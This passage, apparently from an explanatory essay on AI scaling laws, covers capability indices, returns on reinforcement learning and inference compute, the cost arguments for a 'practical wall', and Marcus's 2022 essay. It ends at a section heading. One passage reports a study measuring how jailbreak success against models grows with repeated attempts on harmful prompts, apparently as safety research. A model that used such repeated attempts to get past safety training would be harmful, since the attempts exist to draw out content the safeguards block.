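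A sudden change of slope is harder to produce by changing the measure, because a smooth change of scale bends the whole curve without adding a corner. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such a change by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well they predicted the results of later models. A pair of straight lines described the ECI best, one for models that reason before answering and one for those that don't, with the first rising two to three times as fast. The same was true of the logarithm of METR's time horizon and of an index of mathematics benchmarks.

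A fourth measure, based on the machine-learning test WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models taking the test get only five attempts and no external tools, and only about a year of its data came from before reasoning models. Epoch AI also warns that the three accelerating measures focus on mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers and RL works well.

A second change may have happened more recently. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the AECI, an index of their capabilities. METR thinks AI assistance probably caused much of the gain but found no decisive evidence for this.

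Lewis suggests that part of the 2024 acceleration comes from the measures themselves. METR's suite combines very short software actions with longer tasks, and progress sped up around when models had mastered the short ones. The ECI gained many reasoning-heavy benchmarks around the time reasoning models appeared. If the newer tests separate similar models more sharply, steady progress would appear to speed up on both measures, and their agreement would be weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems. Lewis considers this explanation consistent with the data but far from proven.

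### Whether any scale is the right one

Lewis goes further and denies that general capability has a natural scale at all. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, whereas ten points on a capability index may not represent the same improvement at the bottom as at the top. The index can show which model is better, but the size of the gap depends on the S-shaped function its designers chose. On this view, nobody can say whether capability has diminishing returns to compute, because capability has no natural unit.

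Time horizons are measured in a real unit, minutes, but Lewis finds that treating minutes as a unit of capability leads to absurd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that update would have been a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis instead suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, in which case exponential growth in the horizon reflects linear gains in ability.

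One reply is that nobody has to measure capability in general. Sinha and colleagues expect task length to be a better guide to economic value than accuracy on short questions, because employers pay for labour by the hour. A company can also compare its spending on compute with the revenue from its models, both in dollars, and calculate whether the next tenfold increase in spending would pay for itself. Lewis largely accepts this and calls economic measures the least bad, but doubts that time horizons can stand in for them. As the horizon rose from about one hour to about five, the effect of AI on software engineers' productivity in METR's studies went from a loss of about 20% to a gain of about 20%, though the second figure comes with many caveats.

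The right unit also depends on what the user needs. A 50% chance of success may be useful if a person can quickly check the result, but unsupervised work may require 99%. An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have a 99% horizon of about seven minutes if its failure rate were constant, and about 25 seconds if k were 0.6. Ord notes that two curves fit METR's data about equally well but give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

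## Returns on reinforcement learning and on longer reasoning

Since late 2024, developers have put more of their compute into reinforcement learning (RL) after pretraining and into letting the finished model work longer on each problem, which researchers call scaling inference compute or test-time compute. The extra inference compute can go into a longer chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), several attempts at the same problem, or an agent that tests and revises its own work. The scaling laws for pretraining loss don't cover RL or inference compute, so either could in principle have better returns.

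### The o1 charts

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* includes two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. One plots accuracy against the compute used for RL, and the other against the compute used to answer the questions. Both charts have a logarithmic compute axis and show accuracy rising along a roughly straight line. At the time, larger pretraining runs were reportedly disappointing their developers. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, a newsletter essay from that November, described o1 as a possible way forward even if pretraining had reached a plateau.

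The same essay pointed out that a straight line on these axes means compute must rise exponentially for steady gains in accuracy. In the October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimated the slopes from the charts. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. If the first answer took one unit of compute, the first 30 points took 9 more units and the next 30 took 90. The RL line is about half as steep. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, so every further 10 points took roughly four times as much RL compute. Ord interprets both lines as the middle of an S-shaped curve.

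OpenAI left the numbers off both compute axes. Readers can still work out the slopes, which depend only on ratios, but not the cost. The most expensive answers on the chart cost 100 times as much as the cheapest, but that could mean a dollar compared with one cent, or $10,000 compared with $100. At $10,000 an answer, a person might do the work for less.

### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let the model try again. Suppose it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and someone can recognise a correct answer. The probability that all k attempts fail is

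(1 − p)ᵏ

The chance that every independent attempt at a problem fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, which is eventually faster than any power law. With a 10% success rate per attempt, 44 attempts bring that chance below 1%.

But when Brown and colleagues gave language models many attempts at whole sets of problems in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the average improved only as a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how both can be true. To see how, suppose half of all problems have a success rate of 10%, a quarter 1%, an eighth 0.1%, and so on, with each group ten times harder and half as large as the one before.

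| Attempts | Failure rate at p = 10% | Failure rate at p = 1% | Average failure rate, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 65% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.004% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 8% |

After the first few attempts, each tenfold increase in their number halves the average failure rate, which is a power law with an exponent of 0.30. A hundred attempts are enough to solve the first group of problems, so almost all of the remaining failures come from harder ones. Ten times as many attempts solve the second group, which is half the size of the first. The failure rate on each problem falls exponentially, but the average follows a power law because the remaining problems are increasingly hard.

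The average failure rate after k attempts falls as k^(−b) if the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) for small p. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − p)ᵏ is 1/(k + 1), so the exponent b is 1. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful prompts that attackers used to get past models' safety training. The one clear exception, a small Llama 3 model, supports the explanation. Attackers succeeded on every prompt against it within their budget, so there was no tail of nearly impossible prompts, and the failure rate fell faster than any power law.

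The exponent therefore depends on the test as well as the model. Removing the hardest problems would make the returns look much better even if the model stayed the same. Adding problems the model can never solve would create a floor.

### Longer runs by agents

An agent should do better than blind repetition because it can learn from its earlier attempts. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on open-ended tasks where every submission gets a score, such as speeding up code for AI chips. It compares the agents' progress with that of independent attempts, using Elo ratings, which turn the probability of winning into points. If one side makes n independent attempts and the other makes m, the best attempt overall is equally likely to be any of them, so the first side wins with probability n/(n + m). Under the Elo formula, that is a lead of 400 · log₁₀(n/m). Independent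 attempts therefore gain exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in compute, whatever the task.

Four agents, including Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, worked on 14 problems with up to 100 million tokens per session. At small budgets, several gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens. In the pooled results, all four were still improving at the largest budgets, but slowly enough that starting afresh would have been a better use of the tokens. On one packing puzzle, the model Kimi K2.7 fell below 400 points per tenfold increase at 38 million tokens. Splitting 100 million tokens into three sessions scored 264 points higher than one long session and 355 points higher than ten short ones. A method that also updated the model's parameters during the task slowed down in the same way.

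The strongest human contestants in programming contests lasting 10 to 14 days showed the opposite pattern, gaining more from each doubling of time than from the one before. Liu, Mang and colleagues take this as evidence that people keep learning about a problem in a way the agents don't. The human curves are plotted against hours instead of tokens and include only leading contestants, a choice that may favour people who improved late.

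Where an agent levels off also depends on the model and the test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports results for models given far larger token budgets than usual. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on average, though this figure is imprecise because it rests on only 12 problems. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. In a set of hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The two oldest models on FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off sooner than most of their successors, so a plateau measured on one model is poor evidence of where the next one will level off.

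### Fitted ceilings in reinforcement learning

The largest public study of RL scaling is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and measured its pass rate, the share of correct attempts, on 1,000 problems kept out of training. They fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

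R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

For ScaleRL, the recipe they recommend, B is about 2. With that value, a ninefold increase in compute takes the model from 10% to 90% of its total gain. The middle of the curve looks like a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, much like the o1 charts. Far beyond C_mid, the remaining gap to the ceiling shrinks as C^(−B). This is a power law with a floor again, but the exponent is about 13 times the Chinchilla law's 0.154, so an RL run rises quickly and then flattens abruptly. (The comparison is loose, since the RL curve follows one model through a single run on a fixed set of problems, while the Chinchilla law compares separately trained models.)

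A is the ceiling for one recipe, meaning a particular model, set of problems and training procedure. In one comparison, computing the model's last layer at higher precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. According to the fit, no amount of compute would have taken the original recipe past 0.52, but that limit came from rounding errors. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 and using larger batches also raised the ceiling, though both slowed early progress. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of its RL compute. Fitting a curve to one recipe can't establish a ceiling for RL as a method, because such a ceiling would have to hold for every recipe.

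Even the ceiling for a single recipe is hard to estimate early. When C is much smaller than C_mid, the gain is about (A − R₀) · (C/C_mid)^B. Doubling A − R₀ and raising C_mid by a factor of 2^(1/B) leaves this unchanged, so early results fit a low ceiling and a high one equally well. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) concludes that researchers can't identify the ceiling reliably without runs long enough to reach it. The paper uses a log-linear law instead, and finds that its slope is predictable from the model's pretraining. Khatri and colleagues did forecast their longest run well, but they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it only to 100,000.

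In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) derive both the S-shaped and the log-linear law as approximations to the same process, in which RL shifts a model towards some of the strategies it already has. Their experiments also show that gains from RL and gains from repeated attempts partly overlap. After RL on mathematics, models usually solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. In such cases RL mostly reduces the need for repeated attempts. But on a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, RL raised its success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024.

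### What the gains have cost

Ord uses the slopes of the o1 charts to compare inference compute with RL compute. Going from 20% to 80% on AIME took 100 times the inference compute but would take 10,000 times the RL compute. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and its successor, o3, shows a similar rate, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold. Ord also cites outside estimates that a hundredfold increase in pretraining is worth about a thousandfold increase in inference. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives a similar ratio, with a tenfold cut in training compute requiring about 25 times the inference compute. On Ord's figures, matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining, roughly the step between GPT generations, would take a millionfold increase in RL.

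That last number is the product of several rough estimates and is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord read the slopes off a few points on unlabelled axes, and that better algorithms can change them. In the ScaleRL study, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of an older one. Under that study's formula, if accuracy starts at 0% and has a ceiling of 100%, Ord's 10,000-fold figure corresponds to a B of about 0.3, against about 2 for ScaleRL. The tests and the amounts of compute differ too much for a direct comparison, but a slope from 2024 is a weak basis for forecasts about later recipes.

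Ord also argues, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, that RL helps mainly by letting models make good use of much longer chains of thought, about 30 times longer in one example. Developers pay for training once, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every use. If progress depends on ever longer reasoning, AI labour could become too expensive to replace human labour.

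Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) that total spending per task is the wrong measure, because bigger tasks also cost more when people do them. Suppose a person charges $100 an hour and a model does one-hour tasks for $5. If its successor does eight-hour tasks for $40, spending per task has risen eightfold but is still 5% of the human price. Spending can keep rising in this way indefinitely. The worrying case is when each doubling of task length takes eight times the compute, which Redwood Research considers plausible for some easily checked work once a model is past its efficient range. A two-hour task would then cost $40, a four-hour task $320 and an eight-hour task $2,560, more than three times the $800 a person would charge.

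Redwood Research suspects that progress in 2025 was mostly of the affordable kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its charts use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but are not evidence of which kind is more common. Finding out requires checking whether the cost of tasks at the edge of a model's ability is growing faster than their length.

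Epoch AI adds that high prices don't last. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December, and the cost fell about threefold. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs generally fall 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, the $2,560 task would cost between $256 and $512 a year later, less than the person's $800. The decline may slow, and part of it comes from small, cheap models whose abilities benchmarks probably overstate. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that, for problems the model can already solve, longer reasoning is often a more efficient use of compute than more RL.

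### Why a new method looks like an escape at first

Scaling up RL took little extra compute at first because developers had used so little RL. Khatri and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, with RL compute equal to only 3.75% of its pretraining compute. At that scale, multiplying RL compute by ten raises total training compute by only about a third. The next table assumes that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 15 points to a test score, which is Ord's rate for AIME, and counts pretraining as one unit of compute.

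| RL compute | Total training compute | Score | Points gained per tenfold increase in total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 20 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 35 | 405 |
| 1 | 2 | 50 | 58 |
| 10 | 11 | 65 | 20 |
| 100 | 101 | 80 | 16 |

The return on RL compute follows the same log-linear law in every row, but the return on total compute drops 25-fold because RL grows from a negligible share of the budget to nearly all of it. Someone who sees only the first two steps will therefore conclude that RL has overcome the limits of pretraining, while someone who sees only the last two will conclude that RL has hit its own wall.

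A chart of scores against dates flattens for a related reason. While RL is a small part of the training budget, developers can increase RL compute much faster than total compute. OpenAI increased it more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar jump between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Once RL takes up most of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. With total training compute growing fivefold a year, the law in the table would give about 10 points a year. Scores would rise more slowly because RL compute was growing more slowly, even if RL had no ceiling.

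According to Ord, xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that RL compute had caught up with pretraining compute. Ord expected at most one more tenfold increase before "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". The arithmetic about budgets is sound, but Ord's conclusion that RL training was nearing its effective limit depends on the slope staying the same. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved faster since October 2025, the month of Ord's essay. This is evidence against a general slowdown, though it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from RL.

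## The argument that a small exponent is a wall in practice

A scaling law can hold forever and still stop being useful. If every improvement costs many times as much as the one before, developers will run out of money or electricity while the loss is still falling as predicted. The argument has five steps:

1. The exponent that links loss to compute is small.
2. Models become much more useful only with large cuts in loss.
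3. Each such cut therefore multiplies the compute required by an enormous factor.
4. Nobody can keep multiplying resources by such factors.
5. Scaling will therefore stop mattering, even if the law never breaks.

The third step is arithmetic. Halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/α) times the compute, where α is the exponent. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) points out that this multiplier becomes large when α is small. People disagree about which exponent to use, how far the loss has to fall and how fast resources can grow.

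### A comparison with scientific computing

In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) compare language models with scientific simulation methods, such as dividing space into a grid or estimating a quantity from random samples (Monte Carlo). In both cases the error shrinks as a power of the resources used, so the exponents can be compared.

| Method | Exponent | Resources needed to cut the error tenfold |
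|---|---|---|
| Standard grid method in one dimension | 2 | 3.2 times |
| Monte Carlo | 0.5 | 100 times |
| Language model, generous round figure | 0.1 | 10 billion times |
| Language model, compute exponent from 2020 | 0.05 | 10²⁰ times |

Scientists already find that Monte Carlo methods take a lot of computation. Coveney and Succi acknowledge that language models compare well with grid methods, whose exponent shrinks as the number of dimensions grows and falls below 0.1 beyond 20 dimensions. A passage of 100 ten-letter words has about 1,000 dimensions. But Coveney and Succi still consider an exponent of 0.1 far too low, and conclude that language models can't reach the reliability science requires with any reasonable amount of resources.

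Coveney and Succi reserve the word "wall" for a negative exponent. Their example is a computer that estimates the slope of a curve from two nearby points. Moving the points closer together improves the estimate until rounding errors take over and make it worse. Language models have shown no such reversal, but Coveney and Succi write that their exponents, "albeit positive (wall-free, for now), are simply too small to be sustainable". They therefore regard the debate over whether scaling will hit a wall as a side issue.

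Their main practical example is GPT-4.5, which cost customers 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o. In their assessment, it wrote better and expressed more empathy but made no substantial progress in mathematics or science. They suggest that the exponents are so small because a network's layers can turn ordinary random variation into distributions with many extreme values, which take far more data to estimate accurately. They present this as a likely mechanism and haven't measured it in a large model.

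### Ord's paradox

In *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. With the exponents from 2020, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th and the parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a fixed power of its size, but they rarely see powers above 3. The o1 charts look worse, because each equal gain in test accuracy multiplies the compute required. Ord compares this to brute-force algorithms, which try every possible solution and need exponentially more time as problems grow.

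Whether resource growth counts as exponential depends on how progress is measured. If each extra correct digit is one step, Monte Carlo also needs exponentially growing resources, because every digit takes 100 times as many samples. Scientists use it anyway, so the case against scaling has to rest on how much resources must multiply at each step, and not just on the growth being exponential.

Ord sees a paradox in how such poor scaling has produced such impressive models. One reason is that early AI training was cheap enough for a large company to spend thousands of times more. Another is that a system able to do more than half of all human labour would be valuable enough to justify very high costs. Ord calls the scaling laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling" and considers progress impressive per year but not per unit of resources.

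Ord's position is more cautious than Coveney and Succi's. He thinks that profits from each generation of models might pay for the next until some other constraint prevents it, or until AI systems can improve themselves. The human brain learns from far less data, which Ord takes as a sign that methods with much better scaling exist.

### Total loss or excess loss

The exponent of 0.05 describes the total loss. Exponents fitted with a floor are larger but describe only the loss above it. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, leaving the floor out of a fit to six Pythia models nearly halved the exponent for model size and made the mean squared error almost ten times larger. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* reports a similar change for compute.

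| Source of the exponent | Applies to | Exponent | Compute needed to halve that loss | Cut from a thousandfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Total loss | 0.050 | 1 million times | 29% |
| *Logarithmic-time Schedules*, no floor | Total loss | 0.044 | 7 million times | 26% |
| The same data, with a floor | Excess loss | 0.065 | 43,000 times | 36% |
| Original Chinchilla law | Excess loss | 0.154 | 90 times | 65% |
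| Chinchilla data refitted in *On the origin* | Excess loss | 0.16 | 76 times | 67% |
| Theory of Liu and Gore | Excess loss | 0.167 | 64 times | 68% |

The factors of 90 and one million refer to different reductions in loss, because halving the excess loss of a model near the floor may lower its total loss by less than a tenth.

Coveney and Succi returned to the subject in June 2026 with the physicist Alex Hansen. In *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, they answer critics who say that ignoring the floor makes the exponents look too small. They scale the loss so that it starts at 1 and write it as

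L(N) = p + (1 − p) · N^(−α)

where N is the resource and p is the floor, which they call the pedestal. The slope of the total loss on logarithmic axes is then α multiplied by the excess loss's share of the total. They call this the running exponent. If α is 1/3 and the floor is 0.1, the floor already accounts for half the loss at N = 729, and the running exponent has dropped to 0.17. At N = 1,000,000 it is 0.03. Because modern models use far larger datasets, Succi, Coveney and Hansen conclude that the small exponents are the relevant ones.

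This is correct for the total loss, but the total loss counts unpredictable text as error. Suppose a text records a series of fair coin tosses. A model that gives heads and tails a probability of one half each has a loss of 0.69, and no model can do better. Its running exponent is zero, the same as that of a bad model that has stopped learning. A small running exponent can therefore mean either that improvement takes a lot of compute or that little is left to improve. Only the first supports the claim that valuable improvements are out of reach.

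A second fit in *Logarithmic-time Schedules* is better evidence for the pessimists. It gives an exponent of 0.115 at small scale and only 0.032 at large scale, where halving the excess loss would take 2.6 billion times the compute. If this fit is right, the familiar value of 0.05 may be an average of a fast early phase and a slow later one. But the fitted formula can't represent a curve that steepens, so it could not have shown a larger exponent at large scale.

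Succi, Coveney and Hansen also argue that the exponent is small because the data has a high intrinsic dimension, d, which is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe it. They use a formula by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, in which the exponent is about 4/d. The formula comes from dividing a d-dimensional cube into N smaller ones, each with a side of N^(−1/d). If a model makes a linear approximation inside each small cube, its error is proportional to the square of the side, so its squared error is proportional to the fourth power, or N^(−4/d). Succi, Coveney and Hansen put d at about 100 for language models, which gives an exponent of 0.04. They expect an even smaller exponent for irregular data such as measurements of turbulence.

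This argument has several problems. It introduces 4/d as a lower bound on the exponent, which would allow larger exponents, but then treats it as the actual value. If it were, the Chinchilla law's exponent for model size, about 0.35, would imply a d of about 11. Zhao and Ren derive a more general version in which the exponent also depends on how well the network reuses its parameters, so a better architecture could raise it. *On the origin* also questions whether sequences of separate tokens have this kind of intrinsic dimension.

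### Whether useful gains need large cuts in loss

Coveney and Succi calculate the resources needed to cut the loss tenfold, but no generation of language models has achieved a reduction close to that size. The loss on OpenAI's internal code fell by only about a fifth between GPT-3.5 and the company's recent models. Lorica notes that falling loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. METR's time horizon rose from about 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

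The fall in loss didn't cause all of this improvement, since o3 was much more capable than GPT-4o at about the same pretraining loss. So either small cuts in loss produce large gains in capability, or much of the improvement had other causes. Both possibilities contradict the claim that useful gains need large cuts in loss. But if the second is true, further progress depends on RL and longer reasoning, which also have diminishing returns. Coveney and Succi left reasoning models out of their 2025 analysis, so their calculation doesn't cover the methods behind much of the later progress.

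Some critics told Succi, Coveney and Hansen that loss isn't comparable to the error of a simulation, since developers don't try to bring it to zero and often stop training early to prevent overfitting. The three reply that a sound numerical method should approach the right answer as its resources grow, and that giving up this requirement makes machine learning less reliable as a science. They then accept for the sake of argument that loss is only a "pseudo-metric", but say its slow decline is still unsustainable.

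That reply doesn't fix the second step of the argument. A slow decline in loss is a problem only if models need a large decline to become more useful. Coveney and Succi themselves wrote in 2025 that slightly wrong predictions of the next word often don't matter, and that in rare cases a model gets better while its loss rises. Their figure of 10²⁰ therefore describes what it takes to cut the loss tenfold, and we can infer little from it about what it takes to cut mistakes in answers tenfold.

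The argument is stronger for reliability. Raising a model's success rate from 99% to 99.9% requires a tenfold cut in errors. Nobody has shown that errors fall with an exponent of 0.154, but if they did, that cut would take about 3 million times the compute. This would be a serious obstacle for scientific calculations or unsupervised agents.

### Where the multiplication can come from

The compute for a large cut in loss doesn't have to come from a larger budget. Lu writes the energy needed to reach an excess loss X as proportional to

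X^(−1/α) / efficiency

At Lu's exponent of 0.063, halving X without using more energy would require an efficiency gain of about 60,000 times.

The next table shows how much each source can contribute if current growth rates continue. Chip performance per dollar is growing 1.49-fold a year, spending on training 3.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency threefold at the low end of published estimates.

| What grows | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to 90 times | Years to 1 million times | Years to 10²⁰ times |
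|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 11 | 35 | 115 |
| Chips and algorithms | 4.5-fold | 3.0 | 9.2 | 31 |
| Chips, algorithms and spending | 16-fold | 1.6 | 5.0 | 17 |

When all three grow, the developer gets 90 times the effective compute for 8 times the spending, which is enough to halve the excess loss under the Chinchilla law. A millionfold increase in effective compute would take about 500 times the spending, which is enormous but perhaps possible for the most valuable technology. An increase of 10²⁰ would take more than a billion times the spending. Coveney and Succi are right that nobody could pay for that, but their conclusion depends on requiring a tenfold cut in total loss.

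Ord objects that better algorithms don't improve the scaling behaviour. Each year they reduce the compute needed to reach any point on the curve to about a third, and computer scientists wouldn't consider an exponential-time algorithm much improved by such a constant factor. Liu and Gore partly agree, and note that Muon, a newer method for updating parameters, seems to speed up training by a constant factor without changing the exponent. Davidson, by contrast, discusses methods whose advantage grows with scale, which would change the slope. *On the origin* raises the possibility that choosing the best training algorithm for each model size could remove the power law for model size, since small models may fail mainly because they are hard to train.

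Even if the exponent is fixed, a constant factor that improves threefold every year improves about 59,000-fold in a decade. A small exponent also makes better methods more valuable, though no easier to find, because the same reduction in loss replaces more compute. If a new method lowers the loss by 10% at every scale, matching it with the old method takes (1/0.9)^(1/α) times the compute, which is about 2 times at an exponent of 0.154 and about 8 times at 0.05.

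Recent evidence suggests that researchers are still finding gains in compute efficiency. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who considers such gains a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, partly through AI's own contributions. This is a forecast, and Pachocki's company benefits if people believe it.

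Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The cost of electricity, computing, batteries and DNA sequencing never fell that fast. But the practical-wall argument is about the cost of reaching a new ability, and this finding measures how quickly an existing one becomes cheap.

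Physics is unlikely to stop these gains soon. According to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), current training uses many orders of magnitude more energy than the theoretical minimum for processing information. The paper attributes today's diminishing returns mainly to how slowly algorithms converge and to engineering losses such as idle chips, data movement and cooling. The energy gap leaves a lot of room for improvement, but engineers may not be able to use it.

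### How far spending can grow

The fourth step is clearly true of money. If a training run costs $1 billion today and its cost grows 3.5-fold a year, it will cost about $530 billion in five years and $276 trillion in ten, which is more than twice the annual output of the world economy. A different starting cost would shift these dates by a few years at most, because the cost grows tenfold in less than two years at this rate.

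Developers may have to stop much earlier if the models don't earn enough. With an exponent of 0.05, a tenfold increase in compute raises Ord's measure of accuracy by 12%. Unless compute became cheaper, revenue would have to grow tenfold with each 12% rise in accuracy to keep pace with compute costs. Ord thinks that financial returns could grow much faster than technical measures, but doesn't estimate how much faster. Constantin reports that the Stanford study that described scaling as hitting limits also found that AI "is not yet paying its way".

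The loss would still fall if spending stopped growing, though. With the exponent of 0.154 and the growth rates above, developers would remove up to 21% of the excess loss each year instead of about a third. If better chips were the only remaining source of growth, the figure would be 6%.

The argument therefore establishes that steady progress depends on exponentially growing inputs, and that spending can't supply that growth indefinitely. It doesn't establish when progress will end, because nobody knows how long efficiency will keep improving or how much revenue better models will bring. It also doesn't establish how capable models will be by then, since that depends on how much capability each further cut in loss adds. So far the loss shows no sign of a practical wall. Cotra and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from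 2022 through 2025.

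## How the two sides talk past each other

Few people who argue publicly about a wall in AI specify an exponent or a budget. Most make one of two short arguments: "returns are diminishing, so scaling has hit a wall", or "the line is straight, so there is nothing to worry about". Both describe the same curve correctly, but they reach opposite conclusions because each depends on premises its supporters usually leave out.

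### The missing premises

A power law has diminishing returns at every point, so diminishing returns alone don't show that scaling has hit a wall. Returns were already diminishing in 2019, when GPT-2 was OpenAI's best language model. The return on each unit of compute kept falling through GPT-3 and GPT-4, but each model was still far more capable than its predecessor.

One way to repair the argument is to add that returns have become worse than the law predicted. "Wall" then means a break in the exponent, and a laboratory can test for it by comparing the losses of several new models with forecasts made before training. Another is to add that the next improvement will cost more than anyone can or will pay, and Ord, Coveney and Succi argue along these lines. In that case the law may hold perfectly, and the dispute is about costs and revenue, which loss curves don't measure.

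People who argue from the straight line have to assume that it continues past the largest model measured, that developers can pay to extend it, and that the quantity on the vertical axis is the one people care about. A straight line is weak evidence for the first assumption and no evidence for the other two.

The compute required is especially easy to overlook. If a laboratory has trained a series of models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, the next model is just one more equal step along a logarithmic axis, but training it takes about nine times as much compute as all the earlier models together.

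When all three assumptions are supported, the argument is sound for as many steps as the budget covers. That justifies confidence about the next model or two, but not the conclusion that there is nothing to worry about.

The two premises that people do state are compatible. A power law has diminishing returns and is also a straight line on a log-log plot, so answering "returns are diminishing" with "but the line is straight" doesn't contradict it. Both people can be right about the curve and keep arguing indefinitely.

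### Marcus's 2022 essay

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, published "Deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) reprints two paragraphs as central to the essay. The scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues describe how well a model predicts words, and in one paragraph Marcus argued that this is not the deep comprehension that true AI would need. In the other, he called the laws "mere observations that might not hold forever", like Moore's law.

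Neither paragraph is about diminishing returns. The objection about measurement would stand even if the loss kept falling as predicted indefinitely. The objection about the laws' status implies that the trend could break at some unknown time. The title makes a stronger claim than either paragraph, that scaling has already hit a wall.

Marcus was right that the scaling laws are only observations. Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory to explain them and expected them to fail eventually. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the same point in late 2024, saying that "these are not physical laws" and that some scepticism about them was healthy.

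In the same month as Marcus's essay, the Chinchilla study overturned the 2020 advice on how to split compute between parameters and data, showing how to train better models with the same compute. An empirical law can fail because results are better than it predicts, so uncertainty about the law is a reason to widen the error bars in both directions rather than expect a wall.

Moore's law describes progress over time, so it can slow down simply because the industry stops adding researchers. Slower spending can't break a scaling law, which relates a model's performance to resources such as compute. The slowing of Moore's law is therefore a good precedent for slower yearly progress in AI, but a poor one for a change in the scaling exponent.

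Several of the best-known people in AI answered with ridicule. Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, denied that AI was hitting a wall and added that "cars with AI-powered driving assistance aren't hitting walls, or anything else either". Altman wrote, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic." LeCun joked as if hitting a wall meant that useful applications would stop, a prediction that isn't in the two central paragraphs. Altman's remark contains no claim about scaling. Neither man's reply addressed whether word prediction measures comprehension or how far the scaling laws extend.

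Marcus's objections did apply to a stronger view that some researchers held. Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote in May 2022 that "It's all about scale now!" If this means that bigger models and more data are enough for human-level AI, it requires both that the laws continue and that a lower loss brings comprehension. (De Freitas's own list of remaining work also included making models safer and more efficient, so even this slogan covered more than size.)

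### What became of the forecast

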